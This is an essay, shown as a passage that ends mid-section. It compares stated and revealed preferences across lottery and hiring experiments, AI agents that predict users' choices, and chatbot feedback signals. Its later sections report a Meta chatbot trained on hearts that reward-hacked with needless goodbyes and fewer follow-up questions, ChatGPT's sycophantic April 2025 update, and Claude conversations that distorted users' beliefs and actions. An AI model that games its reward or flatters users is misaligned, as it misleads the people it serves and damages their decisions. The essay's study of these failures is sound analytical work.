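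People in gambling experiments make a different error when they misjudge how the size of the stakes will affect them. In *Risk Aversion and Incentive Effects* (Holt and Laury, 2002), people chose ten times between a safer lottery, paying $2.00 or $1.60, and a riskier one, paying $3.85 or $0.10. The chance of winning each lottery's higher prize rose from 10% in the first choice to 100% in the last. Someone who cared only about average winnings would choose the safer lottery four times and then switch.

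| Prizes | Safe choices out of 10, hypothetical | Safe choices out of 10, paid in cash |
|---|---|---|
| As above | Not asked | 5.2 |
| 20 times larger | 4.9 | 6.0 |
| 50 times larger | 5.1 | 6.8 |
| 90 times larger | 5.3 | 7.2 |

Increasing the prizes made people much more cautious when the money was real, but hardly changed their choices when it was hypothetical. At 90 times the original prizes, a person who makes seven safe choices gives up a lottery worth $245 on average for one worth $169. Fewer than 20 people faced each of the two largest scales because the sessions were expensive. Everyone who played for large cash prizes had played for small ones first, which might have affected their choices. Holt and Laury (2005) removed that problem in *Risk Aversion and Incentive Effects: New Data without Order Effects* by giving each of 168 students only one version. Multiplying the prizes by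 20 raised the average number of safe choices from 5.7 to 6.7 when the money was real, and from 5.6 to 5.7 when it was not.

### A closer match and a worse result

If surveys fail mainly because they differ from the real decision, a survey that closely copies the decision and questions the same people should predict that decision well. Forster and Neugebauer (2024) ran such a survey in *Factorial Survey Experiments to Predict Real-World Behavior*. They first sent 3,002 fictitious applications to German employers who were advertising apprenticeships, varying whether the applicant had a German or a Turkish name. Eight weeks later they asked the same employers to complete a survey about nearly identical applicants, each with a cover letter, a CV and a school certificate, and 480 did.

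In the real applications, a Turkish name lowered the chance of an invitation by 7 percentage points. In the survey it made no difference.

Social desirability bias, the tendency to give answers that make one look good, seems unlikely to be the whole explanation for the mismatch between the survey and real hiring. It could have affected the results on ethnicity, because ethnic discrimination in hiring is illegal in Germany. But Forster and Neugebauer also varied something innocuous, whether the applicant had started college and dropped out, and the survey results differed from real hiring there too. Dropouts did slightly better than other applicants in real hiring, by a statistically insignificant 2.8 points, but 5 points worse in the survey. The survey results came no closer to real hiring when the analysis was limited to employers who scored low on a test of socially desirable answering,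 or to those who took their time. However, the test had just six questions and was not very reliable, so it may have missed some people who were managing their image.

Side-by-side comparison also failed to make the employers' survey answers match their real behavior, although a similar layout may have helped in the Swiss survey. Employers rated eight applicants one by one, then saw all eight on a single page and decided whom to invite. Forster and Neugebauer analyzed those final decisions, which the employers made with plenty of opportunity to compare applicants.

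The burden of acting on a decision may explain more. An interview takes up a firm's time, and a click in a survey doesn't. In *When Do Factorial Survey Experiments Predict Real Behavior?*, Möller and Petzold reviewed 16 studies that compared answers about described situations with observed behavior. Where the burden was low or social norms were weak, surveys often identified the right causes even though they overstated how many people would act. Where the burden was high and norms were strong, as in hiring discrimination, surveys got both the causes and the number of people wrong.

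The Swiss votes fit this pattern if the stakes that matter are the voter's. The norm was strong, since the Swiss constitution prohibits discrimination by origin, but voters lost nothing by rejecting an applicant. Hainmueller and colleagues describe the stakes as high, which they were for the applicants. Being able to choose whose stakes count weakens the explanation, because someone who already knows a study's result can usually find a way to call its stakes high or low. Möller and Petzold's framework would be more convincing if it predicted the results of studies before they were run.

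### Comparing AI answers

The Swiss result gives some support to the way developers collect comparisons, because training on pairs is unaffected when raters overrate every answer by the same amount. Uneven overrating can still change the ranking, as uneven clicking habits can with thumbs-up data. Suppose people would really pay $10 for an everyday product and $9 for a specialty one. With the overstatements that Schmidt and Bijmolt predict for direct questions, they would say $10.90 and $11.52, and the less valued product would rank higher. Raters might similarly overstate how much they would use a long, impressive answer but not a short one.

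Most chatbot comparisons also resemble the forced choice more than the format that performed best. The forced choice overstated the advantage of being born in Switzerland by 21 points, perhaps because people who must choose between two acceptable applicants rely on whatever difference they can see. A developer could show two draft letters side by side and ask of each, "Would you send this?" That would keep the comparison and also reveal when both drafts are bad. It would be easy to try, but none of these studies tried it on AI answers.

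There are several reasons to be cautious about applying the Swiss study to chatbot ratings. Its tables labeled every attribute that mattered, but a rater comparing two drafts of a chatbot's letter may miss a false legal claim in either one because nothing marks it. Reading a real answer is better than reading a description of one, but the rater has no landlord and no deposit at stake. She may also differ from the people who will use the chatbot as much as the Zurich students differed from the voters.

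The study also validated averages rather than individual answers. The ballots were secret, so nobody could check whether a respondent's answers matched her own vote, and the result is weak evidence about whether comparisons can teach a chatbot what one user wants. Individual answers are probably much noisier than the averages. In *Correcting Measurement Error Bias in Conjoint Survey Experiments*, Clayton, Horiuchi and colleagues repeated eight prominent conjoint studies and closely reproduced the published results, yet found that a large part of the variation in people's answers was effectively random. They warn that this noise biases the estimated effects, and that a larger sample alone won't correct the bias. Annotators' scores for AI outputs are also unstable, which suggests that AI developers face the same problem.

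These comparisons treat behavior as the right answer, but it may not be. Hainmueller and colleagues did not ask voters whether they stood by their votes. A survey that perfectly reproduces the penalty of 15 to 19 points for being Turkish or Yugoslav measures a preference that some voters might disown if they saw the figures. Purchases have the same limitation, since a binding auction shows what someone will pay today, not whether she will be glad next month that she bought the item.

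In the hiring study, the survey's failure might be informative. An employer who treats Turkish and German names alike on paper may be lying, or she may believe in that rule but not follow it when she is hurrying through a pile of real applications. Forster and Neugebauer's data can't separate these explanations. The difference would matter to a developer building a tool to screen applicants, because training it on past invitations would teach it the 7-point penalty, while training it on the survey answers would not.

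## Lottery choices and written instructions as guides for an AI agent

The Swiss survey predicted how municipalities voted, but an AI agent that invests or shops for someone has to predict that person's choices. The person can write instructions for the agent or let it learn from their past choices. Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, compared the two methods using lottery choices, which are quick to collect and for which economists have worked out what consistency requires.

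### Thirteen choices or a few sentences

The analysis covers 267 people. Each person made 13 lottery choices, wrote instructions for an AI agent that would make such choices for them, and then made 13 new choices. One copy of Claude Opus 4.5 received a person's first 13 choices, and another received only the person's instructions. Both copies had to predict the new choices, so the test compared both sources against more lottery choices of the same kind.

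Participants had a reason to be honest because they knew that Claude would determine their payment. As in the lottery for the mug, misreporting could only hurt them. Suppose a participant likes safe bets but writes "always go for the biggest prize" because it sounds bold. An agent that followed her instructions would swap her safe lottery for a long shot, which would then determine her earnings.

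The agent given a person's lottery choices correctly predicted 74% of their new choices, and the agent given their written instructions predicted 71%. An agent with no information about the person got 65% right, presumably because people's tastes in lotteries overlap. The instructions therefore raised accuracy by about 6 percentage points and the choices by about 9. The difference between the two agents is statistically clear but small, at 0.4 of a correct prediction per person over 13 questions.

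Two choices were also enough for the agent to do as well as it did with the written instructions, as long as they came from the harder questions or from a set designed to reveal inconsistency. With two easy questions, the agent reached only 68%, since almost everyone answers those the same way.

Ellis and Huang attribute the gap mainly to people's difficulty putting their preferences into words. To test this, they had Claude write instructions based on each person's first 13 choices. An agent using these instructions predicted 73% of the new choices, not significantly different from 74%. Claude's instructions averaged 1,546 characters and often included the words "expected" and "value". People's own instructions averaged 239 characters, or about 40 words, and more often included "highest" and "chance".

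This shows that a text can hold nearly all the useful information in 13 choices. It is weaker evidence that people can't describe what they want, because some may not have tried very hard. The gap was smaller among participants who were more patient or more comfortable with AI, which either a lack of effort or a lack of skill could explain. The AI-written instructions were summaries of observed behavior, not self-reports, and the agent used them without participants confirming that they were accurate.

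The test probably favored the lottery choices, since the agent that learned from them then had to predict more lottery choices. Reward models trained on comparisons likewise looked better when people evaluated them by comparison. Instructions might do better in a task where the new decisions differ from the old ones, because an instruction like "never risk the rent money" applies to many decisions that a list of lotteries doesn't cover.

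The agent given lottery choices was more accurate for 46% of people, the agent given written instructions was more accurate for 28%, and the two tied for the rest. Participants also picked which agent should act for them. Excluding ties, 56% picked the more accurate one, which is not significantly better than guessing. Most (82%) picked an agent they expected to do at least as well as the other, so the problem was inaccurate expectations.

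Some of those mistakes were unavoidable. One question out of 13 is worth 7.7 percentage points, so one or two lucky predictions that nobody could have foreseen could make an agent "better" for someone. The comparison also includes only about 195 people, and its result is compatible with a true success rate of 60%. Still, the result suggests that a developer shouldn't rely on users to know which kind of data represents them best.

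Ellis and Huang repeated the analysis with GPT-5.4 and found similar main results, but instructions written by GPT-5.4 did no better than people's own, at 71%. GPT-5.4 reached 74% when it used the instructions Claude had written, so having an AI write the instructions closes the gap only if the AI writes them well.

### Allais-type patterns

The advantage of choices was largest among people whose choices violated the standard theory of rational choice under risk in ways that economist Maurice Allais described in 1953. The following example uses probabilities from the experiment and invented prizes.

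| | Safer lottery | Riskier lottery |
|---|---|---|
| First pair | A: $30 for certain | B: 80% chance of $40 |
| Second pair | C: 25% chance of $30 | D: 20% chance of $40 |

Many people choose A from the first pair because they don't want to risk a sure $30, and D from the second because 20% and 25% feel almost the same and $40 is more than $30. Each choice seems sensible by itself.

Expected utility theory, the standard theory, doesn't allow the combination. It assigns a value u to each prize, multiplies it by the probability of winning, and assumes that people choose the higher result. If winning nothing has a value of 0, a person who chooses A over B reveals that

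u($30) > 0.8 × u($40)

Multiplying both sides by 0.25 gives

0.25 × u($30) > 0.20 × u($40)

which means that she should choose C over D. This holds whatever values she puts on the prizes, so being very cautious or very greedy doesn't explain choosing A and D.

Lottery C is the same as a 25% chance of receiving A, and D is the same as a 25% chance of receiving B. Someone who chooses A and D therefore prefers A to B, but prefers a 25% chance of B to a 25% chance of A. This breaks the independence rule, under which a preference between two lotteries should not change when both are mixed with the same third outcome (here, a 75% chance of nothing).

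Ellis and Huang gave each participant four opportunities to show a reversal of this kind and counted reversals in either direction, so choosing B and C also counted. A quarter of participants showed none, and 23% showed three or four. Accuracy fell with each reversal by 4.1 percentage points for the agent with the instructions and by 2.6 for the agent with the choices. Their estimates imply that both agents predicted about 77% or 78% of choices for people with no reversals, while for people with four, the agent with the instructions predicted about 61% and the agent with the choices about 68%.

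Ellis and Huang suggest that people with more reversals have more to explain. Someone who follows expected utility theory only needs to tell the agent how much she values different amounts of money. Someone who chooses A and D also has to explain how she treats probabilities, for example that she values certainty and hardly distinguishes 20% from 25%. Few people would think to write that down, even though it shows in their choices.

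Carelessness also adds to the count of reversals. A person who chose at random would show two reversals out of four on average. Random choices are hard to predict by any method, which may be why both agents did worse. Carelessness is a weaker explanation for why the agent with the instructions lost more.

### When people see the conflict

Predicting a pattern in a person's choices doesn't show that the person approves of it. Leonard Savage, one of the founders of expected utility theory, violated the theory when he first saw Allais's problem. Dietrich, Staras and Sugden recount in *Savage’s response to Allais as Broomean reasoning* that he then convinced himself he had made an error. An agent trained on his first answers would have learned a pattern that he later rejected.

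Researchers have since tested whether other people react as Savage did. They look at what a person decides after seeing that two of her own judgments conflict.

In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) first asked 110 people, mostly Ohio State University students, which rules they wanted their choices to follow. The study explained six rules using colored circles that stood for unknown lotteries. The rules included independence, transitivity, irrelevant alternatives and dominance. Under the irrelevant-alternatives rule, someone who picks A from A, B and C should also pick A when only A and B are available. Under the dominance rule, someone should take a lottery if it offers a better chance of winning more than any given amount.

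Accepting a rule could affect a participant's payment. If she accepted transitivity and the experimenters drew that decision for payment, they asked her to choose between A and B and between B and C. If she chose A and then B, they chose A over C for her. If she had rejected the rule, she chose between A and C herself. She therefore had a reason to accept only rules she was happy to follow with any lotteries.

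About 85% of participants accepted each rule, but those who did were no less likely to break it. In lottery choices designed to produce violations, they broke it 30% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had not accepted it, a difference that could be due to chance. Nielsen and Rehbeck then showed each broken rule on screen next to the choices that conflicted with it. Participants could change a lottery choice, drop the rule, do both, or leave everything as it was.

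| Rule | Conflicts | Changed the lottery choice | Dropped the rule | Did neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All six rules | 468 | 47% | 13% | 37% |
| Irrelevant alternatives | 63 | 78% | 2% | 19% |
| Transitivity | 41 | 66% | 5% | 17% |
| Independence | 96 | 34% | 16% | 47% |
| Dominance | 194 | 29% | 21% | 49% |

In the remaining cases, participants did both or made changes that still broke the rule.

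Overall, people sided with the rule more than three times as often as with their choice. Nielsen and Rehbeck conclude that many violations are mistakes by the person's own standards. But for the independence rule, which Allais-type patterns break, the most common response was to do nothing.

When participants leave a conflict unchanged, their reason is unclear. They left half of the dominance conflicts unchanged, although it is hard to think of a reason to want a lottery with worse odds. Some probably didn't see the problem, and others may have been tired. The share of conflicts they left unchanged rose from 31% the first time a rule came up to 40% the last time, and from 33% to 65% in a version of the experiment with more conflicts to review.

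Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020), in *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, asked 596 Cornell students to make hypothetical investment choices for retirement. They showed students the same choice in different forms, for example as a two-stage gamble with a 50% chance of reaching a second 50% chance, and as a single gamble with a 25% chance. When a student's answers differed, the screen showed both and, without stating any rules, asked whether the situations were different enough to justify different choices.

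Of these students, 237 repeated the whole experiment two to four weeks later. They revised 46% of their inconsistent pairs to make them consistent. Over the two sessions, their inconsistencies fell from 22.4% to 8.4% of the possible number. When they changed an answer, they said 46% of the time that they had made a mistake, and 38% of the time that answering the questions had changed what they wanted. The second reason suggests that the experiment helped to create the preference, which is not quite the same as correcting an error.

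One kind of inconsistency did not decline. Some students made different choices depending on whether they had earlier turned down a safe investment, and they did so about as often at the end (14.2% of the time) as at the beginning (13.9%). Benjamin and colleagues think this may be a real preference for some people.

### Correction or pressure from the experimenter

People who revise their answers may only want to look consistent or please the experimenter. To test for this, Nielsen and Rehbeck included the opposite of each rule. The opposite of transitivity, for example, says that someone who prefers A to B and B to C should choose C over A. People who only wanted to please would have treated both kinds of rule alike, but only about 11% of participants accepted the opposite rules. When those participants' lottery choices conflicted with an opposite rule they had accepted, they changed their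 choices 20% of the time, compared with 47% for the sensible rules, and dropped the rule 35% of the time.

For independence, however, the comparison gives little evidence that people were correcting mistakes. In a second experiment, Nielsen and Rehbeck tested independence and its opposite online with 500 people. Those who had accepted independence changed their lottery choices in 31% of conflicts, the same rate as those who had accepted its opposite. If people revise just as readily to follow a rule that makes no sense, their revisions can't show that they regard breaking independence as an error.

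Participants who scored above average on a test of careful reasoning were less likely to favor the independence rule when it conflicted with their lottery choices. They changed their choices in 27% of conflicts and dropped the rule in 30%, compared with 36% and 17% for participants with below-average scores. This result fits poorly with the view that reflection leads people toward the standard theory.

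In *Reconsidering mistakes*, Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026) reanalyzed the laboratory data one rule at a time. People revised their choices significantly more often to follow a sensible rule than its opposite in only two cases, irrelevant alternatives and transitivity. The researchers repeated the experiment online with 451 people for the irrelevant-alternatives rule and found the same result, with smaller effects. The null results for the other four rules are less informative because so few people accepted the opposite rules. For one of the four, the laboratory data contain only seven conflicts with the opposite rule.

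Benjamin and colleagues also checked whether students felt pressure to change their answers. They asked students to reconsider some pairs of answers that already agreed, and students changed only 1.9% of them, so people don't change their answers whenever someone asks them to look again. The check couldn't detect pressure to be consistent, because those pairs had no inconsistency to remove. Students rarely said that they had answered as they thought the experimenters wanted, but people who give in to pressure may not notice or admit it.

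Benjamin and colleagues acknowledge that their own design gave students some hints. Students read on the screen that they had chosen one option in one question "but" the other option in another. The researchers recommend using "and" in future experiments. They also criticize Nielsen and Rehbeck for presenting rules without reasons to break them. A simple rule can be appealing when a person doesn't see what she would give up by following it.

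In 1974, Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky gave people arguments for and against Savage's version of the independence rule and found that many continued to break it. They had only 29 participants and used hypothetical money, but later experiments with real payments reached the same conclusion. In one of these, 147 people made a pair of choices like Allais's. The 60 who broke the rule then read an argument for following it, and 32 of them switched. The 87 who followed the rule read Allais's argument for breaking it, and 31 of them switched to the pattern he defended. Because the switches nearly canceled out, about as many people broke the rule after reading the arguments as before.

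In *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026) redesigned Nielsen and Rehbeck's experiment to reduce the pressure. They left out the opposite rules, whose presence may have made the sensible ones look better, and called each rule a "choice assistant" instead of a "decision rule". All 237 participants reviewed their choices, including those who had rejected a rule or never broken it.

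They also included pairs of lotteries in which people might have a reason to choose "wrongly". In one pair, the first lottery has slightly better odds overall, but there is a 20% chance that it pays nothing while the second pays €30. Someone who would hate that outcome might deliberately choose the second lottery, even though this breaks the dominance rule.

Participants accepted a rule 61% of the time on average, well below the 85% in the original experiment. A quarter of all results were violations that Herweg and colleagues could clearly classify. They call 70% of these intentional, because the participant rejected the rule and kept breaking it, and the other 30% mistakes, because the participant accepted the rule and corrected her choices.

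The 70% figure is probably too high. A participant who rejected a rule at the start, broke it, and then clicked through the review without changing anything counts as an intentional violator. Someone who accepted the rule and clicked through in the same way is classified separately as unclear. Inattention can therefore increase the number of intentional violations but not the number of mistakes. Herweg and colleagues also changed several parts of the design at once and did not test independence, so the difference from the original results can't be attributed to pressure alone.

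These experiments support treating some inconsistencies as mistakes. The evidence is good for choices swayed by irrelevant alternatives, where the result replicated in a new sample, and fairly good for intransitive choices. It is poor for Allais-type patterns, because people revise toward the independence axiom about as readily as away from it, and arguments can persuade them either to accept or to reject it.

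### Whether an agent should copy the pattern

Data that predict a person's next choice well may preserve patterns that she would reject. In the study by Benjamin and colleagues, the students who returned for a second session had begun the first with an average of 1.1 sets of circular choices and ended it with 0.1, after reviewing their choices. When they started afresh a few weeks later, they had 0.8, which fell to 0.2 by the end of the session. A developer who tested an agent on the fresh choices would have rewarded it for predicting circular choices, even though the students went on to remove most of them.

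Their revised answers were only slightly more stable than their first ones, agreeing across the two sessions 72% of the time rather than 68%. This is some evidence that reflection brought out a lasting preference, but an agent would still have to deal with the many answers that changed between sessions.

In Ellis and Huang's experiment, removing inconsistencies would have reduced predictive accuracy only a little. They also fitted a standard expected-utility formula to each person's first 13 choices, using a single measure of how much she disliked risk, and it predicted 75% of her new choices. The formula's underlying preferences can't include Allais-type reversals, yet it did as well as Claude, which could have reproduced them. The reason may be that 13 choices are too few to separate a real pattern from noise. An agent with years of someone's purchase records might learn her inconsistencies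 much better, which would sharpen the conflict between predicting her and serving her.

An agent with both kinds of data also has to decide which to follow when they conflict. The two Claude agents made different predictions for 25% of the new choices. Given both the choices and the instructions, Claude followed the instructions in 67% of these cases, while GPT-5.4 followed them in 49% of the cases where its own two agents disagreed. Ellis and Huang suggest that Anthropic's training gives more weight to what users say they want, but they did not test this. The 3-point difference in accuracy implies that the Claude agent with the choices was right in about 56% of the disagreements, so Claude's reliance on the instructions probably made its predictions worse.

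Ellis and Huang scored their agents against each person's next choice, so a lower score may not mean that an agent made worse decisions for the user. Their results don't show which agent people would side with on reflection. A developer could find out by showing each person a few cases where the two agents disagree, explaining what each agent relied on, and asking which lottery the person wants. The developer should give a reason for each option and avoid calling either one an error, to limit the pressure to be consistent.

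## Hearts and thumbs in Meta AI, ChatGPT and Claude

The participants in the lottery experiments answered because a researcher asked them to. Chatbot users can also volunteer an opinion by reacting to an answer, such as with a heart, thumbs-up or thumbs-down. These reactions cost the developer almost nothing, and unlike paid annotators, the users who leave them may lose a deposit or harm a relationship if the answer is bad.

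Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic have all published evidence on what users reward with their reactions, but they assessed it differently. Meta compared hearts with later hearts and with return visits. OpenAI's staff took an update that users had liked and judged it against the company's rules for ChatGPT. Researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere had a language model search rated conversations for signs of harm, including regret. None of them later asked users whether they stood by their reactions.

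### Why Meta chose hearts

Users of Meta AI, Meta's chatbot, can hold a finger on a message and choose a heart. They do this for about 0.1% of messages. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta trained a chatbot to get more hearts.

They wanted a reaction that was plentiful across Meta's traffic, clearly positive or negative, and associated with longer-term satisfaction. To check the last of these, they compared new users' reactions on their first day with retention, defined as being active between 8 and 14 days later. They controlled for several other factors, such as how many prompts the person sent on the first day. When the share of messages with a heart was 10 percentage points higher, the odds of retention were 1.08 times as high. The same difference in share corresponded to 1.05 times the odds for thumbs-up and 0.93 times for thumbs-down.

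An odds ratio of 1.08 does not mean that 8% more people came back. Suppose that 30% of new users normally return. The odds are then 0.30 / 0.70, or 0.429. Multiplying by 1.08 gives 0.463, and converting back gives

0.463 / (1 + 0.463) = 31.6%

so the increase is 1.6 percentage points.

A difference of ten percentage points in hearts is also 100 times the average rate of one heart per thousand messages. The most successful version of Meta's chatbot raised the rate from 0.1% to 0.128%. Even if hearts caused people to return, that change would increase a retention rate of 30% by less than 0.005 percentage points, or about five people in 100,000. Hearts may not cause anyone to return, since people who enjoy chatting with a bot are probably more likely both to leave hearts and to come back.

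Retention is also observed behavior, and it doesn't show that people endorse their use of a product, since an unwilling addict also comes back. The association between hearts and retention is therefore weak evidence that training a model to earn more hearts would bring people back, and even weaker evidence that they would be glad to have returned.

### Turning hearts into a reward

Han and colleagues built a dataset of one million chatbot messages, each with up to ten earlier turns of the conversation. They labeled a message 1 if it had received a heart and 0 otherwise. They trained a small version of Llama 3, Meta's language model, to predict the label, using the yes/no formula for reactions.

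Only one message in a thousand had a heart, which would have made almost every label 0, so they oversampled messages with hearts until these made up 10% of the data. This multiplies the odds of a heart by about 111, which adds 4.7 to every reward but doesn't change the ranking of answers.

The zeros are a bigger problem, because a zero means only that the reader left no reaction. Nearly all readers leave none, including most of those who liked the answer. A warm goodbye can therefore score higher than an explanation of a tax form that more readers liked, because people who like a goodbye are more likely to leave a heart.

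Hearts in Meta's data were skewed toward emotional bonding with the AI, recommendations and personal writing, and users often gave one to end a conversation warmly. The reward model trained on this data was poor at telling factual answers from false ones. It also sometimes gave low scores to appropriate refusals, and filtering the training data barely helped.

It did predict hearts well, though. Given a later message that had received a heart and one that hadn't, it would score the first higher about 85% of the time. Han and colleagues also scored ten versions of the chatbot on the same 10,000 prompts and compared the average scores with results from A/B tests, in which a company randomly assigns users to different versions. The scores correlated at 0.95 with the measured changes in how often users gave hearts. Ten versions is a small sample, but even the lower end of a rough 95% interval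 is about 0.80. None of the ten had been trained directly to earn hearts, so the result doesn't show how accurate the predictions would be for a chatbot trained to score highly.

In a separate experiment, Han and colleagues tested whether a reward model needs pairs of answers to the same prompt. They took a public dataset of comparisons, kept one answer from each pair, and labeled it 1 if the rater had chosen it and 0 otherwise. The resulting model was only about 3% less accurate at predicting choices than one trained on the full pairs. This suggests that reactions to single answers can be a workable format for training, but a rater had judged every answer in the experiment, which isn't the case when users choose whether to heart an answer.

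### What the chatbot learned

Han and colleagues trained three versions of a larger Llama model, using separate reward models for helpfulness, safety and hearts. The helpfulness and safety rewards came from expert annotators' judgments and had weights of 0.7 and 0.3 in every version, while the weight on hearts varied. During training, the model generated four answers to each prompt and was updated on the one with the highest score.

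| Version | Weight on hearts | Change in heart rate (95% interval) | Average helpfulness reward | Answers containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0 | | 1.53 | 0.72% |
| Moderate | 0.1 | +9.7% (0.7% to 18.7%) | 1.46 | 2.0% |
| Aggressive | 0.3 | +28% (18.7% to 37.4%) | 1.28 | 2.8% |

Meta tested each version on at least a million live prompts. In a million prompts, the baseline would receive about 1,000 hearts, the moderate version 1,097 and the aggressive version 1,280. The intervals treat every prompt as independent, but one user can leave many hearts, so the real uncertainty is larger. The 28% gain would probably still be statistically significant after correcting for this, but the 9.7% gain might not be.

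Han and colleagues describe the loss in helpfulness as 4% for the moderate version and 16% for the aggressive one. Those percentages don't mean much, because only differences between Bradley-Terry scores matter. The aggressive version scored 0.25 lower than the baseline. If that gap were the same on every prompt, the formula would predict that annotators prefer the baseline's answer 56% of the time. For the moderate version, the figure is just under 52%. The rate of safety violations on prompts designed to provoke them also rose, from 11.4% to just under 13% in both versions.

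The most visible change was in tone. Answers became more cheerful and had more exclamation marks, while their length hardly changed. The rate of heart reactions rose most in role-playing, relationship support and casual companionship.

The chatbot also learned to say goodbye more often. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to have a heart, and the aggressive version overused phrases such as "Bye! Sending Love!" When one user repeatedly typed gibberish, that version said goodbye every time. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. This is reward hacking, in which a system raises its score by exploiting a flaw in the reward instead of doing the job better.

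The goodbyes probably explain little of the 28% gain. If messages with "bye" kept earning twice the average number of hearts, increasing their share from 0.72% to 2.8% would raise the overall heart rate by only about 2%. Most of the gain must have come from something else, presumably the warmer tone. A developer who removed every unnecessary goodbye would still have a chatbot trained to be more effusive, and would need to find out whether users were better off with it.

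Han and colleagues suggest rewarding hearts only when an answer also scores high on helpfulness, instead of adding the two scores. That should allow the model to say goodbye when the user is leaving, but discourage it from doing so when she has just said hello. It would be less effective against answers that are warm but wrong if the annotators whose ratings inform the helpfulness reward also missed the errors.

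### The ChatGPT update of April 2025

OpenAI had a similar problem with ChatGPT, which 500 million people were using each week. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), an update to GPT-4o, then the default model, combined several changes that had each looked beneficial individually. One of them added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

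The update did well in OpenAI's standard evaluations and in A/B tests with a small number of users. The A/B tests tracked thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between answers shown side by side, and patterns of use. Some expert testers said the model's behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy in its release process. OpenAI trusted the users' response and completed the release on April 25.

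Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, give a fuller account based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Engineers narrowed many candidate versions to a handful, which they tested on users. Users preferred the answers of one version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that HH was too eager to validate people and to keep the conversation going, but OpenAI chose it because of its test results.

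Meta had used retention to justify its choice of hearts. OpenAI withdrew a version within days even though it had done better on both return visits and users' stated preferences. Two measures aren't independent checks if flattery improves both, as may have happened with the ratings and rankings in *PRISM-X*.

Complaints began almost immediately. One user mockingly asked about opening a "soggy cereal cafe", and ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. More seriously, OpenAI says the model validated doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions. Late on Sunday, April 27, the company changed ChatGPT's standing instructions to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

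The complaints came from OpenAI's most vocal users, who selected themselves just as people who click a thumb do, so they don't show that users in general rejected flattery once they had seen enough of it. Some of the testers who liked HH may have kept liking it. When OpenAI released the less validating GPT-5 that August, some users complained that it was colder and that they had lost a friend. The judgment that HH was a mistake rests mainly on OpenAI's Model Spec, its published rules for how its models should behave, which discourage sycophancy.

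It is also uncertain how much of the flattery came from the thumbs. Employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the company had traced the problem to giving too much weight in training to exchanges that users liked. OpenAI itself has said only that user feedback probably amplified the shift. According to chief executive Sam Altman, the March version that OpenAI restored was also too sycophantic, so the reward added in April can't be the whole explanation. Training the same update with and without the thumbs reward would give a better answer, but OpenAI has not published such an experiment.

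OpenAI said in its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. In August 2025, it reported in *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* that it had changed how it used feedback and was improving its measures of long-term usefulness, but it did not say how much weight thumbs still had in training. It also said that it still paid attention to whether users returned daily, weekly or monthly, as a sign that ChatGPT was useful.

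According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the head of ChatGPT told employees in October that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo with a goal of increasing daily active users 5% by the end of the year.

### What Claude users approve of

The Meta and OpenAI cases show what happened to chatbots that companies trained or selected using reactions. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined the reactions themselves, using a sample of more than 500,000 Claude conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. Claude Opus 4.5 read the conversations for signs that the AI might distort a user's beliefs, value judgments or actions.

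Sharma and colleagues distinguished conversations with the potential for distortion from those containing evidence that it happened. They compared the share of thumbs-up ratings in each group with the share across all rated conversations.

| What might be distorted | Example of the potential | Approval where there was potential | Approval where there were signs it had happened |
|---|---|---|---|
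| Beliefs | Claude confirms that strangers are conspiring against the user | Above average | Above average |
| Value judgments | Claude declares a partner "toxic", and the user accepts the verdict | Above average | Well below average |
| Actions | Claude writes a whole message to an ex-partner for the user to send | Above average | Well below average |

The pattern for actions looks like the change of mind a developer would want to know about. For example, a user likes a ready-made message, sends it, and then finds that it damaged the relationship or didn't sound like her. In a separate sample of ordinary Claude conversations, some users who had sent such messages wrote things like "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition".

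But Sharma and colleagues compared different conversations, not the same person's reaction before and after. The low approval also partly reflects how the categories were defined. Expressions of regret were among the signs that Claude Opus 4.5 was used to detect, and people who tell Claude they regret following its advice are unlikely to give it a thumbs-up. The result does show that thumbs can capture regret when a user comes back to express it, but a user who regrets the message and never reopens the chat leaves no record of that regret.

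More worryingly, users who showed signs of having adopted a false belief still approved more often than average. In the sample of ordinary conversations, most of these users continued to believe what Claude had validated, and some had ended relationships or lost money. They may be satisfied because they haven't discovered the error, so asking them to rate the conversation later might not help either.

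The above-average approval for potential distortion has several possible explanations. Users may like being validated and having decisions made for them, as experiments with flattering chatbots also suggest. Trusting people may be more likely both to hand over decisions and to click thumbs-up. Approval may also be higher because Claude did what the user asked when it wrote the whole message, while the average includes many conversations in which it failed. Sharma and colleagues found the same pattern in every subject area, so a difference in topics doesn't explain it, but they had no data on how the same users would have rated a more careful answer.

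The classification is also imperfect. Sharma and colleagues report that more than 95% of the AI's severity ratings were within one level of a human's rating. That is a lenient test on a scale of none, mild, moderate and severe, because someone who answered "mild" every time would be within one level of everything except "severe". The comparison of approval rates depends on the boundary between mild and moderate, so an error of one level can put a conversation in the wrong group.

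The proportion of rated conversations with potential for distortion also rose during the year, but this could reflect a change in who leaves feedback. Suppose users rate 1,000 conversations, including 50 with potential for distortion and 400 with complaints about simple errors. If a better model halves the complaints, the same 50 conversations rise from 5% to 6.25% of the total. Sharma and colleagues mention this possibility and do not attribute the increase to any particular version of Claude.

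### A preference model that did not take sides

If users approve of these conversations, a reward model trained on human judgments might encourage more of them. Sharma and colleagues tested this with a standard reward model, which they call a preference model. Anthropic had trained it to favor helpful, honest and harmless answers.

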